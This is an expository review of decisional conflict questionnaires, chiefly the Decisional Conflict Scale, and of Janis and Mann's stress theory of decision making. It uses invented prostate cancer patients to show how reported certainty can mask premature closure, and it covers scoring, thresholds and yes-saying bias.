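# Decisional Conflict and Certainty Scales and the Risk of Premature Closure

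## What a feeling of certainty can and cannot show

Decisional conflict is uncertainty about which course of action to take. It typically arises when the options involve risk, loss or a trade-off between things a person values, and people who experience it tend to waver between options and delay the decision. Health researchers measure it with short questionnaires in which people rate how sure they feel about a choice, how well they feel they know the options, how clear they are about what matters to them and how supported they feel. The most widely used is the Decisional Conflict Scale (DCS), which O'Connor introduced in *Validation of a decisional conflict scale* (1995). A low score means that the person reported little conflict.

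Researchers use these scores to judge decision aids, which set out options, benefits and harms, and often help people weigh them. *Item response theory analysis and properties of decisional conflict scales* (Pozzar, Berry and Hong, 2019) notes that such interventions are often evaluated by their ability to reduce decisional conflict. This practice assumes that people who report less conflict have, on the whole, decided better. If an AI system helped people think through a choice, and its developers judged it by how clear users said they felt, they would be making the same assumption. It is open to doubt in both settings, because people can come to feel sure either by examining a choice closely or without examining it at all.

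### Two patients who are sure

Alan and Brian are invented patients. Each has localized prostate cancer, meaning cancer that has not spread beyond the prostate, and can choose active surveillance, surgery to remove the prostate, or radiotherapy. Under active surveillance, doctors monitor the cancer closely and keep curative treatment available in case it progresses. Treatment can damage urinary, sexual and bowel function. In its guideline, the American Urological Association (AUA) tells clinicians to weigh those risks along with the danger from the cancer and the patient's life expectancy, other illnesses and preferences.

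Alan takes a few weeks to decide. He works through a decision aid and talks to both a surgeon and a radiation oncologist, as the review *The contemporary management of prostate cancer* advises for men who need treatment. He finds that he could live with some loss of sexual function, but that years of repeated tests with the cancer still inside him would wear him down, so he chooses surgery.

Brian sees one surgeon, who tells him kindly and with complete confidence that an operation is the sensible choice for a man of his age and that he will be fine. Brian is relieved and agrees on the spot. He could not say what radiotherapy involves, and nobody has asked him how he would feel about incontinence. When a researcher later gives the two men a questionnaire, both report that they are sure.

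Brian's route to a decision is plausible. The systematic review *Key Determinants Influencing Treatment Decision-Making for and Adherence to Active Surveillance* lists the physician's recommendation and the language used in consultations among the factors that influence whether men choose surveillance. Brian's surgeon may be a good one, everything Brian heard may be true, and surgery may turn out to suit him well. The two men made the same choice with the same confidence and differ only in how they reached it.

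The difference matters because the decision is preference-sensitive, meaning that it has more than one reasonable option and the best one depends on what the person values. AUA News applied this term in 2022 to the choice of how to manage localized prostate cancer, and concluded from it that clinicians have a duty to elicit patients' values as well as inform them. Research Advocacy Network's *Decision Aids* gives much the same condition for when developers usually build a decision aid.

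The term "preference-sensitive decision" is useful for describing how far the ordinary variation in what people care about changes which option is best. Some people in the field think the term is empty. A 2013 post on KevinMD recounts a conference at which speakers repeatedly said that there is "no such thing", since every decision involves preferences. This is literally true, as even a patient who refuses antibiotics for a dangerous infection is acting on a preference, but the degree to which preferences change the best option still differs between decisions. In prostate cancer, it differs with the level of risk. For low-risk disease, the AUA tells clinicians to recommend surveillance as the preferred option. The charity Prostate Cancer UK sets out similar recommendations for the lowest of the Cambridge Prognostic Groups, a British classification by risk. Surveillance comes first, with surgery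 or radiotherapy for men whom it does not suit or who find it unacceptable. In the next group up, which includes Alan and Brian, doctors should offer a choice between all three. Cancers in this group are confined to the prostate, but either the cells look somewhat more abnormal under the microscope or the blood level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein marker, is moderately raised.

Certainty, in this literature, is a person's own report of being sure which option to choose, not a forecast of how that option will turn out. Alan can be certain that surgery is the right choice for him and also think it quite likely to leave him with side effects. Values clarity is a person's own report of knowing which benefits and harms matter most to them. Brian could sincerely report that getting rid of the cancer matters most to him, but this is clear to him partly because he has never weighed that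 aim against any other.

### Premature closure and sensible stopping

Brian's decision is a case of premature closure, which means settling on an option before examining the available alternatives and relevant considerations. Everyone has to stop deliberating at some point to make a choice, usually with questions still open. Stopping is sensible when further search is too unlikely to change the choice to be worth the effort.

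In decision analysis, inquiry is worth continuing while *p* × *g* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the probability that further inquiry would change the choice, *g* is how much better the new choice would be for the person, and *c* is the burden of the inquiry in time, money and worry. Newman-Toker (2013), in *From Possible to Probable to Sure to Wrong*, gives an example from diagnosis in which *p* is close to zero. Doctors gave a patient with headache and word-finding difficulty a CT scan of the brain and then an MRI. A clear CT would have led to an MRI anyway, because CT misses too much, and so would an abnormal CT, because the surgeons would need the better image. Newman-Toker therefore judges the CT redundant.

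The cost term *c* also matters, because in an emergency it rises by the minute and a narrow search may be the best one available. In *Judgment and decision making under stress*, Kowalski-Trakofler, Vaught and Scharf list premature closure among the reported effects of stress, but they also note that narrowed attention can help by screening out nonessential information.

By this test, Alan stopped sensibly. He could read about more variants of radiotherapy, but he has already seen that his choice depends on how he feels about living with an untreated cancer, and more reading is unlikely to change that. Brian has no such grounds for stopping. A plain account of the effects on continence and sexual function might change his mind, and he cannot tell whether it would. Even if he would have chosen surgery anyway, his closure was premature because of what he had reason to believe when he stopped.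 Premature closure is therefore hard to observe, since it depends on what a person had considered and what the remaining information could have done, and neither is visible in the choice.

Doctors already use the term "premature closure" for a kind of diagnostic error. Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005), in *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, define it as a failure to continue considering reasonable alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. This happened to the patient with the headache. A biopsy pointed to vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, and his doctors began treatment on a provisional diagnosis. Over the following months they came to regard the diagnosis as certain and recorded it that way in the notes, although repeated scans showed the lesions growing. A second biopsy found an aggressive brain tumour.

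Brian's case resembles a diagnosis made too soon, and the term "premature closure" is sometimes used for both. The review *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* found that some articles apply it to clinical decisions made without the necessary information, as well as to diagnoses. But the two differ in a way that affects measurement. A diagnosis is true or false, so a later biopsy can expose a mistake, but it can't show that surgery was the wrong choice for Brian, because that depends partly on how he would have weighed the harms if he had thought about them. In this report, "premature closure" refers to choices like Brian's unless the context is diagnostic.

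The medical debate also gives a good reason not to call Brian's decision a failure. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, argue that premature closure results from doctors' confidence in an early, misleading hypothesis and is not itself a bias. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, replies that even this explanation may concede too much to the idea of bias. A striking early finding is clinical information, and a rational diagnostician should shift towards the diagnosis it supports. By the same reasoning, a surgeon's recommendation is evidence, and a layman who gives it great weight is behaving reasonably.

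On the medical facts, Brian seems right to trust the surgeon's knowledge of complications over his own guess. But the recommendation also contains a judgement about which risks are worth taking for which benefits, and the surgeon has no expertise in that unless he has asked Brian what matters to him. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* argues that doctors cannot recommend the right treatment without understanding how the patient values the trade-offs. If the surgeon had spent twenty minutes finding out what Brian could and could not live with, and had recommended surgery on that basis, Brian's trust would have been much better founded, but his questionnaire answers could have been exactly the same.

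### Four combinations

A patient can report low or high conflict after either good or poor deliberation. Good deliberation here means that a person has considered the reasonable options, has roughly correct beliefs about them and has weighed them against what he cares about, regardless of how things turn out. Two more invented patients, Colin and Derek, complete the four combinations.

| | Good deliberation | Poor deliberation |
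|---|---|---|
| **Low reported conflict** | Alan compared the options, found one that suited him and is sure. | Brian accepted a confident recommendation without comparing the options and is sure. |
| **High reported conflict** | Colin compared the options, found two of them nearly balanced and is torn. | Derek has avoided the leaflets, leans towards whoever spoke to him last and is torn. |

Colin has done everything Alan did. He dreads incontinence about as much as he dreads living with an untreated cancer, so surgery and surveillance are almost equally good choices for him. His uncertainty accurately reflects a close decision, and it would be odd to treat it as a defect in his thinking. Derek is uncertain because he has yet to find out what the options are, and learning about them would probably help.

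A single overall score distinguishes the upper row from the lower one but not the two columns from each other, because Alan and Brian can get the same low score, and Colin and Derek the same high one. If a low score counts as success, Brian counts as a success and Colin as a failure.

Separate ratings help distinguish one of these pairs, Colin and Derek. Colin would probably report that he knows the options well but cannot choose. Derek is aware of what he lacks, so he would report that he neither knows the options nor can choose, and a researcher could often tell the two apart from their detailed answers. Even detailed answers would not distinguish Brian from Alan, because Brian does not realize what he lacks and would also rate himself as informed, clear about his values and sure. A questionnaire about feelings cannot detect this kind of unnoticed ignorance, which is likely to be involved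 in the most important cases of premature closure.

Patients' answers on these scales are still direct evidence of how they feel, which matters in its own right to someone losing sleep over cancer. A high decisional conflict score also gives a clinician good reason to offer help. But we need a further argument to count a low score as evidence that the patient deliberated well.

### Terms for judging a questionnaire

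An *item* is a single statement or question, such as "I feel sure about what to choose", with a set of possible answers. A *subscale* is a group of items that researchers score together because they think the items reflect one thing. *User Manual* (O'Connor, 1993), the manual for the DCS, groups three items about knowing the options, their benefits and their risks into a subscale for feeling informed. Other subscales cover values clarity, support, uncertainty and how a person rates the decision itself.

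*Internal consistency* is the degree to which people answer the items of a scale in step, so that someone who scores high on one tends to score high on the others. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For a scale of *k* items,

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

where variance is a measure of how widely scores spread across people. If the items have nothing to do with each other, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If everybody gives the same answer to every item, so that only the people differ, alpha is 1. Adding items usually raises it. A high alpha indicates that the items belong together and nothing more. Ten rewordings of "I feel sure" would give an alpha near 1, with Brian as consistent as anyone.

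*Validity* is the degree to which a scale measures what its users take it to measure. Researchers test it indirectly, for example by checking whether scores differ between groups that ought to differ, such as people who have made a decision and people who are delaying one, or whether scores predict something later, such as regret. A scale is always valid for a particular use. OHRI's *Decisional Conflict Scale*, the page on which the Ottawa Hospital Research Institute distributes the questionnaire, describes it as a measure of "personal perceptions". Strong evidence that it measures those perceptions would not show whether it also measures how well anyone deliberated.

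For a test that sorts people into two groups, *sensitivity* is the share of people with a condition whom the test flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Newman-Toker applies the same idea to the patient with the supposed vasculitis. He felt better on steroids, and his doctors took this as confirmation, but steroids also relieve the swelling around brain tumours. His improvement was non-specific because it would have appeared under either diagnosis. Feeling sure may also be non-specific, since people may feel it whether they are right or wrong.

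A test's sensitivity and specificity depend on which condition it is supposed to detect. Suppose that 100 men take a screening test for decisional conflict, that 40 of them are in conflict, and that the test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90 percent. It flags 36 of the 40 and wrongly flags 6 of the other 60, so it detects conflict well. Now suppose that 40 of the same 100 men have deliberated poorly, and that 20 of these are in conflict like Derek and 20 are sure like Brian. If the test's error rates are the same among these men, it flags 18 of the 20 who are in conflict and 2 of the 20 who are sure. Its sensitivity as a test for poor deliberation is 50 percent, and 18 of the 20 men it misses are sure of their decision.

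## Janis and Mann's theory of conflict and careful choice

Someone may be sure of a decision because nothing has made them doubt it. In *Decision making*, the psychologists Janis and Mann (1977) proposed a theory of how this happens, which O'Connor later drew on for the DCS. They argued that important decisions cause stress, and that the amount of stress affects how carefully people choose. People under very little stress see no reason to look into their options, while those under a great deal panic or try not to think about the decision. People search for and weigh options best under moderate stress, provided they expect to find a satisfactory solution.

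In this theory, a person is in decisional conflict when he wants both to accept and to reject a course of action. According to Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, the conflict becomes more stressful with the number of goals he expects to leave unmet and the importance of the needs behind them. When a threat or an opportunity makes him consider a change, stress also rises with his commitment to his current course. A man who has promised his family that he will avoid surgery would therefore find a worrying scan more stressful than a man who has made no such promise.

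### Four questions and five coping patterns

How a person copes depends on his answers to four questions. Suppose a man on active surveillance learns that his tumour has grown slightly.

He first asks whether the risks are serious if he does not change course. If he thinks they are not, he continues with surveillance without considering anything else, which Janis and Mann call *unconflicted adherence*. If he thinks they are serious, or might be, he asks whether the risks of changing are serious too. If those seem slight, he switches to a new course without examining it closely, which they call *unconflicted change*. *Validation and invariance across age and gender for the Melbourne Decision-Making Questionnaire* (Filipe, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) describes this as adopting whichever new course is most obvious or most strongly recommended.

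If both staying and changing seem risky, the man is in conflict, and he asks whether he can realistically hope to find a better solution. Without that hope, he falls into *defensive avoidance*. He may put the decision off, hand it to someone else, or settle on the least objectionable option and *bolster* it, which means exaggerating its benefits and playing down its harms.

If he does have hope, he asks whether there is enough time to search and deliberate. When time seems too short, he becomes *hypervigilant*. He is very anxious, glances over the most obvious alternatives and seizes the first one that seems to offer a way out. When there seems to be enough time, he is *vigilant*, searching thoroughly and appraising the options even-handedly before he chooses.

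Brian, the patient who agreed to surgery on the spot, fits unconflicted change. He believed that leaving the cancer alone was dangerous, and he thought the operation was safe because the surgeon had assured him he would be fine. He therefore had no reason to ask whether there was a better option. If the surgeon had described the chance of incontinence, Brian might have seen serious risks both in having the operation and in leaving the cancer alone. He would then have left the consultation more conflicted and, according to the theory, more likely to look into radiotherapy and surveillance.

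### What vigilance requires

Janis and Mann break vigilance down into seven criteria. Within the limits of his abilities, a vigilant person does the following:

1. He considers a wide range of alternatives.
2. He takes stock of everything he wants from the choice and the values it involves.
3. He weighs what he knows about the costs, risks and benefits of each alternative.
4. He searches hard for new information that would help him evaluate them.
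5. He takes in new information and expert judgement correctly, even when it counts against the option he prefers.
6. Before the final choice, he goes back over the consequences of every known alternative, including those he had ruled out.
7. He plans in detail how to carry out the choice, and what to do if the known risks materialize.

Each criterion is a matter of degree, and Janis and Mann suggested imagining a rating from zero to ten on each. They expected people who meet the criteria to reach their objectives more often, to stick to their decisions and to be more satisfied with them.

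The list describes good deliberation in much more detail than a rating of certainty can. All but the last criterion concern what a person does before choosing, so an observer could check many of them without asking how the person feels. However, the list has no rule for when to stop. Alan, who stopped sensibly, would still lose marks for not reading about further variants of radiotherapy. Tait raises the same problem when she asks at what point doing more to meet a criterion begins to harm a decision, and how a person with limited time should trade one criterion against another.

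The balance sheet is an exercise for applying some of these criteria. For each option, a person lists the gains and losses for himself and for other people. The University of Udine's *Personal Balance-Sheet* divides these into tangible effects, such as health or money, and subjective ones, such as self-image or other people's approval. For surgery, Alan might list the loss of some sexual function and the end of years of repeated tests, then the effect of each on his wife. For surveillance, he might list the worry and some embarrassment at seeming to do nothing about a cancer. He then uses his judgement to choose and does not have to add anything up.

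The usefulness of a balance sheet depends on what a person knows to put in it. The encyclopedia article *Decisional balance sheet* quotes a criticism that people may lack the imagination and background knowledge to fill in simple lists of pros and cons. Brian would have this difficulty, but the gap under radiotherapy on his sheet would at least be obvious.

### Why calm is ambiguous

In this theory, a person has no reason to search until he sees serious risks both in keeping to his present course and in changing it, so careful search requires some conflict. The conflict is needed only before the choice, and a vigilant person may well feel settled once he has finished, as Alan does. A low conflict score after a long search is therefore consistent with vigilance, but a low score from someone who has only just learned of the decision suggests that he has not yet seen what is difficult about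 it.

Calm can also come from complacency or avoidance. In its description of how people choose occupations, the University of Calgary associates both unconflicted change and defensive avoidance with low stress and anxiety. Defensive avoidance starts from severe conflict, but the conflict subsides, at least for a while, when the person keeps reminders of the threat out of mind or denies that there is a problem. If a patient did this between two appointments a fortnight apart, his score could fall a long way even though he had learned nothing.

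Bolstering could have the same effect. Tait describes a 1969 experiment in which people bolstered their preferred option before committing to it. A patient might therefore talk himself into an operation, and feel sure about it, before he signs the consent form.

People who decide in a hurry are more likely to have doubts afterwards. In another experiment that Tait describes, business students analysed case studies with a deadline of either five or 45 minutes. Those given five minutes were less confident in their solutions and more often said they would have preferred a different, more complex strategy. A measure of certainty would have detected some of their difficulty, but it would miss people who have managed to stop thinking about the problem.

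### Testing the theory

Janis and Mann built their theory on research into emergencies such as floods, air raids and severe illness, and proposed to extend it to any decision that causes some worry. They acknowledged that no study had yet tested the theory decisively. Some of their supporting evidence also had other explanations. In one experiment, students had to choose between an unpleasant taste and a loud noise, and their heart rates were highest when they announced their decisions. Tait points out that the prospect of the taste or the noise could have caused this, rather than the need to decide.

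A later attempt to test the theory had a more basic problem. In 1982, Perry, Lindell and Green reported interviews with 230 people living at three distances from Mount St Helens while the volcano threatened to erupt. They expected those living closer to perceive more risk and to be less complacent. Perceived risk did not differ between the three groups, so the comparison could not test the theory. The researchers still counted the result as support because everyone seemed to be worried and looking for information. Tait is right to reject this conclusion, because the researchers reached it only after their planned comparison had failed.

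The psychologist Giora Keinan obtained much better evidence in 1987, on the narrower question of whether stress makes people stop searching too soon. He had 101 students solve problems on a computer, with a set of alternatives to consider for each problem and no time limit. Some were exposed to a stressor they could control, others to one they could not, and the rest to none. The students under stress were more likely to offer a solution before considering all the alternatives, and they went through the alternatives less systematically. Control over the stressor made no difference.

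Keinan's measure comes close to observing premature closure directly because it depends on what people examined rather than how they felt. It could still count some sensible stopping as premature, since a student who sees an obviously correct answer has little reason to read the others. But the unstressed students had the same opportunity to stop early and did so less often. How students went through the alternatives was also correlated with whether they answered correctly, which suggests that the skipped alternatives often mattered.

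Klein and Baradell (1993), in *Relationship of life stress and body consciousness to hypervigilant decision making*, gave 61 students Keinan's analogy task and looked at the stress already in their lives. The more anxious students were at the time, the worse they did. This is weaker evidence than Keinan's because finding the analogies hard could have made some students anxious.

Keinan's results support the claim that stress can cut a search short, but not the whole theory. The students who searched best were under no added stress, whereas Janis and Mann expected people under very little stress to be careless. Janis and Mann could fairly reply that their theory concerns decisions with real consequences, and that laboratory problems rarely arouse the stress it describes. But then Keinan's experiment cannot be strong evidence for their account of moderate stress.

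Searching quickly and incompletely is also not always a mistake. In 1997, Johnston, Driskell and Salas found that hypervigilant processing could serve people better than vigilant processing on a naturalistic task, one that resembles real working conditions. Filipe and colleagues cite their paper for a description of hypervigilance that includes limited consideration of alternatives and rapid evaluation of the data. Janis and Mann treated that kind of search as part of a panicked and defective response, but a person can search quickly without panicking. This does not help Brian much, because he had weeks to decide.

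### Executives under stress

Tait tested the predicted curve on real decisions. She sent questionnaires to executives at about 950 manufacturing companies and received 438 replies, 263 of them from companies that had recently opened or expanded a plant or were planning to. The executives rated how stressful, rushed, risky and important the decision was. They also reported how many alternative sites they had considered, how many attributes of the sites they had researched, how far they had estimated the risks and how far they had re-examined the alternatives. If the theory is right, these last four measures should be highest under moderate stress.

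| Average reported by executives | Low stress | Moderate stress | High stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of alternatives considered | 3.17 | 3.67 | 2.92 |
| Number of attributes researched | 10.83 | 12.33 | 9.76 |
| Estimation of risks (rating) | 3.49 | 3.81 | 4.10 |
| Re-examination of alternatives (rating) | 2.60 | 2.69 | 3.34 |

The first two rows have the predicted shape, but the differences are small compared with the variation between executives. The curve for the number of alternatives fell just short of statistical significance, and the number of attributes had no reliable relationship with stress. The ratings in the last two rows kept rising from the lowest stress level to the highest. Tait concluded that the theory had very limited support.

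Her study could easily have missed a real curve. The executives were recalling decisions up to five years old, and few of them were probably close to panic when choosing a factory site. If "high" stress in this sample was only moderate compared with the stress of a flood or a cancer diagnosis, the study did not reach the levels at which search should break down. The rising ratings also do not prove that more stress led to better thinking. Tait suggests that a very stressed executive might compulsively go over the same alternatives, including ones with no merit, and brood on the risks without getting closer to a decision.

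She also found that the four measures of vigilance were only weakly correlated with one another (0.08 to 0.24), with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.43. An executive who considered many sites had not necessarily researched them well. The weak correlations could partly reflect the use of a single question for each measure, but they are a reason not to treat vigilance as one quantity.

Tait also asked executives whether they had at first lacked confidence that they could find the best solution, and she meant to include the answers in her measure of stress. She left them out because they had almost no relationship with how stressful, rushed, risky or important the decision felt. Her test therefore provides little evidence about the role of hope, which separates vigilance from defensive avoidance in the theory. This finding also suggests that doubt about finding a good answer and stress about a decision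 can vary independently, even though Janis and Mann connect them closely.

*Coping with stressful decisions* provides some separate support for the role of hope. Participants described a romantic decision and a decision about their studies that they were facing, and three weeks later reported how they had dealt with them. Their belief in their own ability to cope influenced the coping patterns they reported. This belief is close to, but not quite the same as, the hope of finding a good solution, since a person can feel capable and still think all their options are bad.

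Contrary to the theory, vigilant executives were no more satisfied with their decisions than the others. Executives who had felt less stress were more willing to make the same decision again, but Tait notes that people may simply look back less favourably on decisions that were unpleasant to make. The clearest benefit of searching was accuracy. When executives had researched more attributes, their comparisons of the two locations agreed somewhat better with published data, although the correlation was only 0.20.

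### What survives

The curve is the weakest part of the theory. Apart from a hint in her own data, the main support Tait reports is Brecher's 1979 study of the Israeli government in the crises of 1967 and 1973. He concluded that decision makers considered alternatives more carefully as stress rose to a moderate level, and less carefully as it became intense. But he was coding descriptions of two crises with a model derived from the theory, which leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

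The five patterns usefully describe how people decide, but they are hard to tell apart in practice. Tait notes that unconflicted adherence differs from both unconflicted change and defensive avoidance on only one of the criteria for vigilance. She doubts that anyone could test the full theory, because producing extreme stress in an experiment would be unethical and people who deceive themselves do not report their own decisions reliably.

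The claim that careful search requires conflict is too strong. Keinan's unstressed students searched carefully because they had a task to do. In experiments by McAllister, Mitchell and Beach, which Tait also reviews, people chose more analytical strategies when they were accountable for a decision, for example because they would have to defend it to their peers. Accountability may cause some stress, but it gives people a reason to search even if they see little risk in the options. A more defensible claim is that conflict is one common reason to search, and that people who lack it often need another.

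Calm is ambiguous if people sometimes feel settled because they have overlooked a risk or stopped thinking about it. That is plausible whatever the exact shape of the curve relating stress to search.

### The Melbourne questionnaire

The theory also has a questionnaire of its own. Mann and three colleagues published the Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire in 1997 as an improvement on an earlier one from Flinders University. UBC Sauder's *Melbourne Decision Making Questionnaire* lists its four scales, with an example from each:

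- **Vigilance:** "I like to consider all of the alternatives."
- **Hypervigilance:** "Whenever I face a difficult decision I feel pessimistic about finding a good solution."
- **Procrastination:** "Even after I have made a decision I delay acting upon it."
- **Buck-passing:** "I prefer to leave decisions to others."

People answer each of the 22 items with "not true for me" (0), "sometimes true" (1) or "true for me" (2). Vigilance and buck-passing have six items each, for totals of 0 to 12, and the other two scales have five items each, for totals of 0 to 10. Unlike the DCS, which covers one particular choice, this questionnaire covers how a person usually decides. Each pattern has its own score, so someone can score high on both vigilance and procrastination.

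In the 1997 study, Cronbach's alpha for the scales ranged from 0.74 to 0.87, and a model with four separate patterns fitted the answers better than models with fewer. Filipe and colleagues found the same four scales among 523 Portuguese adults. People who scored higher on vigilance tended to report more satisfaction with life and more confidence as decision makers. The structure did not hold in the Swedish and Brazilian versions, which dropped items or a scale.

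According to a summary on the website Psychology Roots, the 1997 findings validated vigilance, hypervigilance and defensive avoidance (in the form of procrastination and buck-passing). The findings show that people's descriptions of themselves fall into these groups, but not that the four questions about risk, hope and time lead people into one pattern or another, or that people who describe themselves as vigilant search more thoroughly. Someone who likes to consider all the alternatives may still overlook most of them in a particular case, and the links with life satisfaction and confidence could partly reflect a general tendency to describe oneself favourably.

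The questionnaire also has no scale for unconflicted change, the pattern that best fits Brian. According to Filipe and colleagues, its developers considered assessing this pattern through rationalization, a scale in the Flinders questionnaire, but the final version does not include it. Brian might well score high for vigilance and low for everything else, because he is careful in most of his affairs and was not anxious, slow or reluctant to decide about his cancer. To find out whether he had been vigilant in this decision, a researcher would have to ask him which treatments he had considered and what he knew about each.

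## The Decisional Conflict Scale: items, scoring and validation

People fill in the DCS about one specific choice, so it suits Brian's case better than the Melbourne questionnaire. O'Connor developed it because researchers had no instrument for evaluating decision aids or for working out what help a person needed. She took the concept of decisional conflict from Janis and Mann, and its outward signs from the North American Nursing Diagnosis Association, which had made it a nursing diagnosis in 1988. The signs include wavering, delay and dwelling on the drawbacks of the alternatives.

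According to O'Connor, some uncertainty comes from the decision itself, and the rest comes from conditions that other people can do something about. A person may feel uninformed, be unclear about what matters to him, lack support or feel pushed towards one option. Colin, for example, is uncertain mostly because he finds two treatments almost equally good, while Derek is uncertain mostly because he has avoided the leaflets. O'Connor wanted a scale that covered the uncertainty, the conditions that add to it, and how people rate the decision they make.

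### The items

The 1995 version had three groups of items to match. Naye, Sasseville and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement properties of the decisional conflict scale in people living with chronic non-cancer pain*, explain that the middle group, on the conditions that add to uncertainty, later became three separate subscales. This makes five in the current version:

| Subscale | Number of items | Sample item |
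|---|---|---|
| Informed | 3 | "I know the risks and side effects of each option." |
| Values clarity | 3 | "I am clear about which benefits matter most to me." |
| Support | 3 | "I am choosing without pressure from others." |
| Uncertainty | 3 | "This decision is easy for me to make." |
| Effective decision | 4 | "I expect to stick with my decision." |

Before these 16 items, people tick the option they prefer or "unsure". This answer does not count towards the score, but people are then told to answer the rest "considering the option you prefer". An undecided person can hardly know whether they will stick with their decision, and Pozzar and colleagues note that only people who have made the decision receive the four items on effective decisions, while everyone else answers the other 12.

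O'Connor labels the ends of the effective decision subscale "good decision" and "bad decision". Its four items cover whether people feel they made an informed choice, think it shows what is important to them, expect to stick with it and are satisfied with it. Brian could strongly agree with all four on the way home from his only consultation, and his score would then be at the "good decision" end.

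The scale has two other research versions. One turns the 16 statements into questions, with answers from "yes" through "probably yes" and "unsure" to "no". The other has 10 items and is for people with limited reading skills, who answer "yes", "unsure" or "no". It leaves out the four items on effective decisions, the item on whether the decision is easy, and the item on whether the benefits or the risks matter more. For everyday clinical practice, the SURE test reduces the scale to four yes/no questions.

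### Scoring

In the standard version, "strongly agree" scores 0, "agree" 1, "neither agree nor disagree" 2, "disagree" 3 and "strongly disagree" 4. The total is

DCS score = (sum of the 16 item scores / 16) × 25

which runs from 0 (no conflict) to 100 (extreme conflict). Researchers score each subscale in the same way, dividing by its own number of items.

Suppose Derek has reluctantly put his name down for surgery and fills in all 16 items. He disagrees with the three items on being informed (9 points) and the three on uncertainty (9), gives the middle answer on values (6) and agrees that he has support (3). His answers on the effectiveness of the decision add up to 10. The sum is 37, so his total score is 37 / 16 × 25 = 57.8. His subscale scores are 75 for both feeling informed and uncertainty, 50 for values clarity, 25 for support and 62.5 for the effectiveness of the decision. Changing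 one answer by one step would move his total score by about 1.6 points.

Some papers report averages on a scale from 1 to 5 rather than 0 to 100. Subtracting 1 and multiplying by 25 converts them, so an average of 2.5 becomes 37.5. Readers should also check the direction of the scoring. *Associations between fear of medical imaging radiation, risk perception, and patient decisional conflict* describes giving 5 points for "strongly agree" and treats high totals as severe conflict, although its sample question is whether patients know what their options are. The researchers may have reversed the answers without mentioning it. If they did not, the patients they rated most conflicted were the ones who felt best informed.

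O'Connor associates total scores below 25 with carrying out decisions, and scores above 37.5 with delaying them or feeling unsure about carrying them out. Pozzar and colleagues cite a 1998 trial of a decision aid about hormone therapy after the menopause as the source of these thresholds. The thresholds therefore describe what people tended to do next, not the point at which conflict becomes harmful.

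Researchers have nevertheless used both numbers as cut-offs for significant conflict. A person who answers "agree" to every item has a sum of 16 and a score of 25. *Power asymmetry and embarrassment in shared decision-making*, a study of German patients, counted a score of 25 or more as significant conflict, so this person would have qualified. *Decision‐Making Readiness and Its Influencing Factors Among Lung Cancer Patients Receiving Chemotherapy* required a score above 25, so the same person would not have qualified. It seems odd to describe patients as significantly conflicted when they have agreed that they are informed, supported, sure and satisfied.

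The choice between 25 and 37.5 makes a larger difference. *Decision-making capacity, distress and decisional conflicts of patients with advanced cancer* reports an average score of 27.3 among the 45 patients who completed the whole scale. It uses 37.5 as the threshold for clinically significant conflict, which is well above this average. Under the German study's threshold of 25, the same average would count as significant conflict. *Current status and influencing factors of decision conflict among surrogate decision-makers* uses both thresholds and calls conflict between them "moderate", although O'Connor gives no interpretation for scores in that range.

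Scores from the 10-item version are not equivalent to scores from the standard one, even though both run from 0 to 100. On the short version, "yes" scores 0, "unsure" 2 and "no" 4, so a person who is fairly confident about everything gets 0 on it and 25 on the long version. Pozzar and colleagues showed this effect by taking men's answers to the long version and merging "strongly agree" with "agree" and "strongly disagree" with "disagree". The average score for values clarity fell from 34.9 to 25.2, and the average for support fell from 29.8 to 21.6.

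### Agreeing with everything

In the current version, agreement with any item lowers the score. The original 1995 wording, as reproduced by EMERGE, a catalogue of survey measures at the University of California San Diego, had five items on which agreement indicated conflict, such as "This decision is hard for me to make" and "I feel pressure from others in making this decision". Researchers reversed the scores for these five before adding up the total.

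The change matters because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they are given, out of politeness, tiredness or a wish to be finished. Survey researchers call this yes-saying or acquiescence. Suppose a patient ticks "agree" for all 16 items without reading them. On the current version, he scores 25, which is on the edge of the settled range. On the 1995 version, he would have scored 1 on each of 11 items and 3 on each of the other five, for a sum of 26 and a score of 40.6, which is on the conflicted side of both thresholds.

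The old version would also have mismeasured his conflict, but his answers would have looked suspicious, since he would have agreed both that the decision was hard and that the best choice was clear. The current version's uniform wording removes this warning sign, but it helps people who read quickly or with difficulty, because they often misread items that switch direction. Researchers still disagree about which problem is worse. Chen, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Modified Decisional Conflict Scale for Primary Caregivers in Long-Term Care Facilities*, adapted the scale for relatives in Taiwan who decide whether a resident should go to hospital, and kept reversed items partly to reduce yes-saying.

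Naye and colleagues' survey suggests that answers to the DCS can lean strongly towards agreement. They analysed the answers of 1,103 English-speaking Canadians with chronic pain, who filled in the scale about the hardest decision they had faced in their care. Over 60 percent agreed or strongly agreed with the items, and fewer than 5 percent disagreed. Yet 71 percent of the same people had difficulty understanding what healthcare providers told them about their condition. It would be surprising if so many people who had trouble following their doctors had been well informed about the hardest choice they faced, although a person may struggle to understand doctors in general and still know the options in one decision.

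The researchers suggest that people may have adapted to long-term care, given answers they thought would look good, or rationalized the decision afterwards. They also point to the absolute wording of the items. A patient who knows most of the risks has no natural way to say so in response to "I know the risks and side effects of each option". A tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content would produce the same pattern, and a survey whose items all point in the same direction cannot distinguish that tendency from real confidence.

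Yes-saying (agreeing with statements regardless of their content) is less of a problem in a randomized trial than when a clinician interprets one patient's score or a researcher compares populations with different habits of answering. Randomization should put roughly equal numbers of yes-sayers in each group, so the difference between the groups' average scores is still meaningful. However, yes-sayers' scores are already low and cannot fall much further, which makes a useful decision aid look less effective than it is.

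### Reliability and differences between groups

O'Connor tested the scale on 909 people deciding about influenza vaccination or breast cancer screening. Some of them filled it in again two weeks later, and their two scores correlated at 0.81. Cronbach's alpha, which measures internal consistency, ranged from 0.78 to 0.92. Later research has mostly found similar results, and the German study cites a review of 54 studies with an average alpha of 0.88. These are good figures for a short questionnaire, although yes-saying contributes to them. If some people agree with everything and others do not, answers to the items will correlate for that reason alone.

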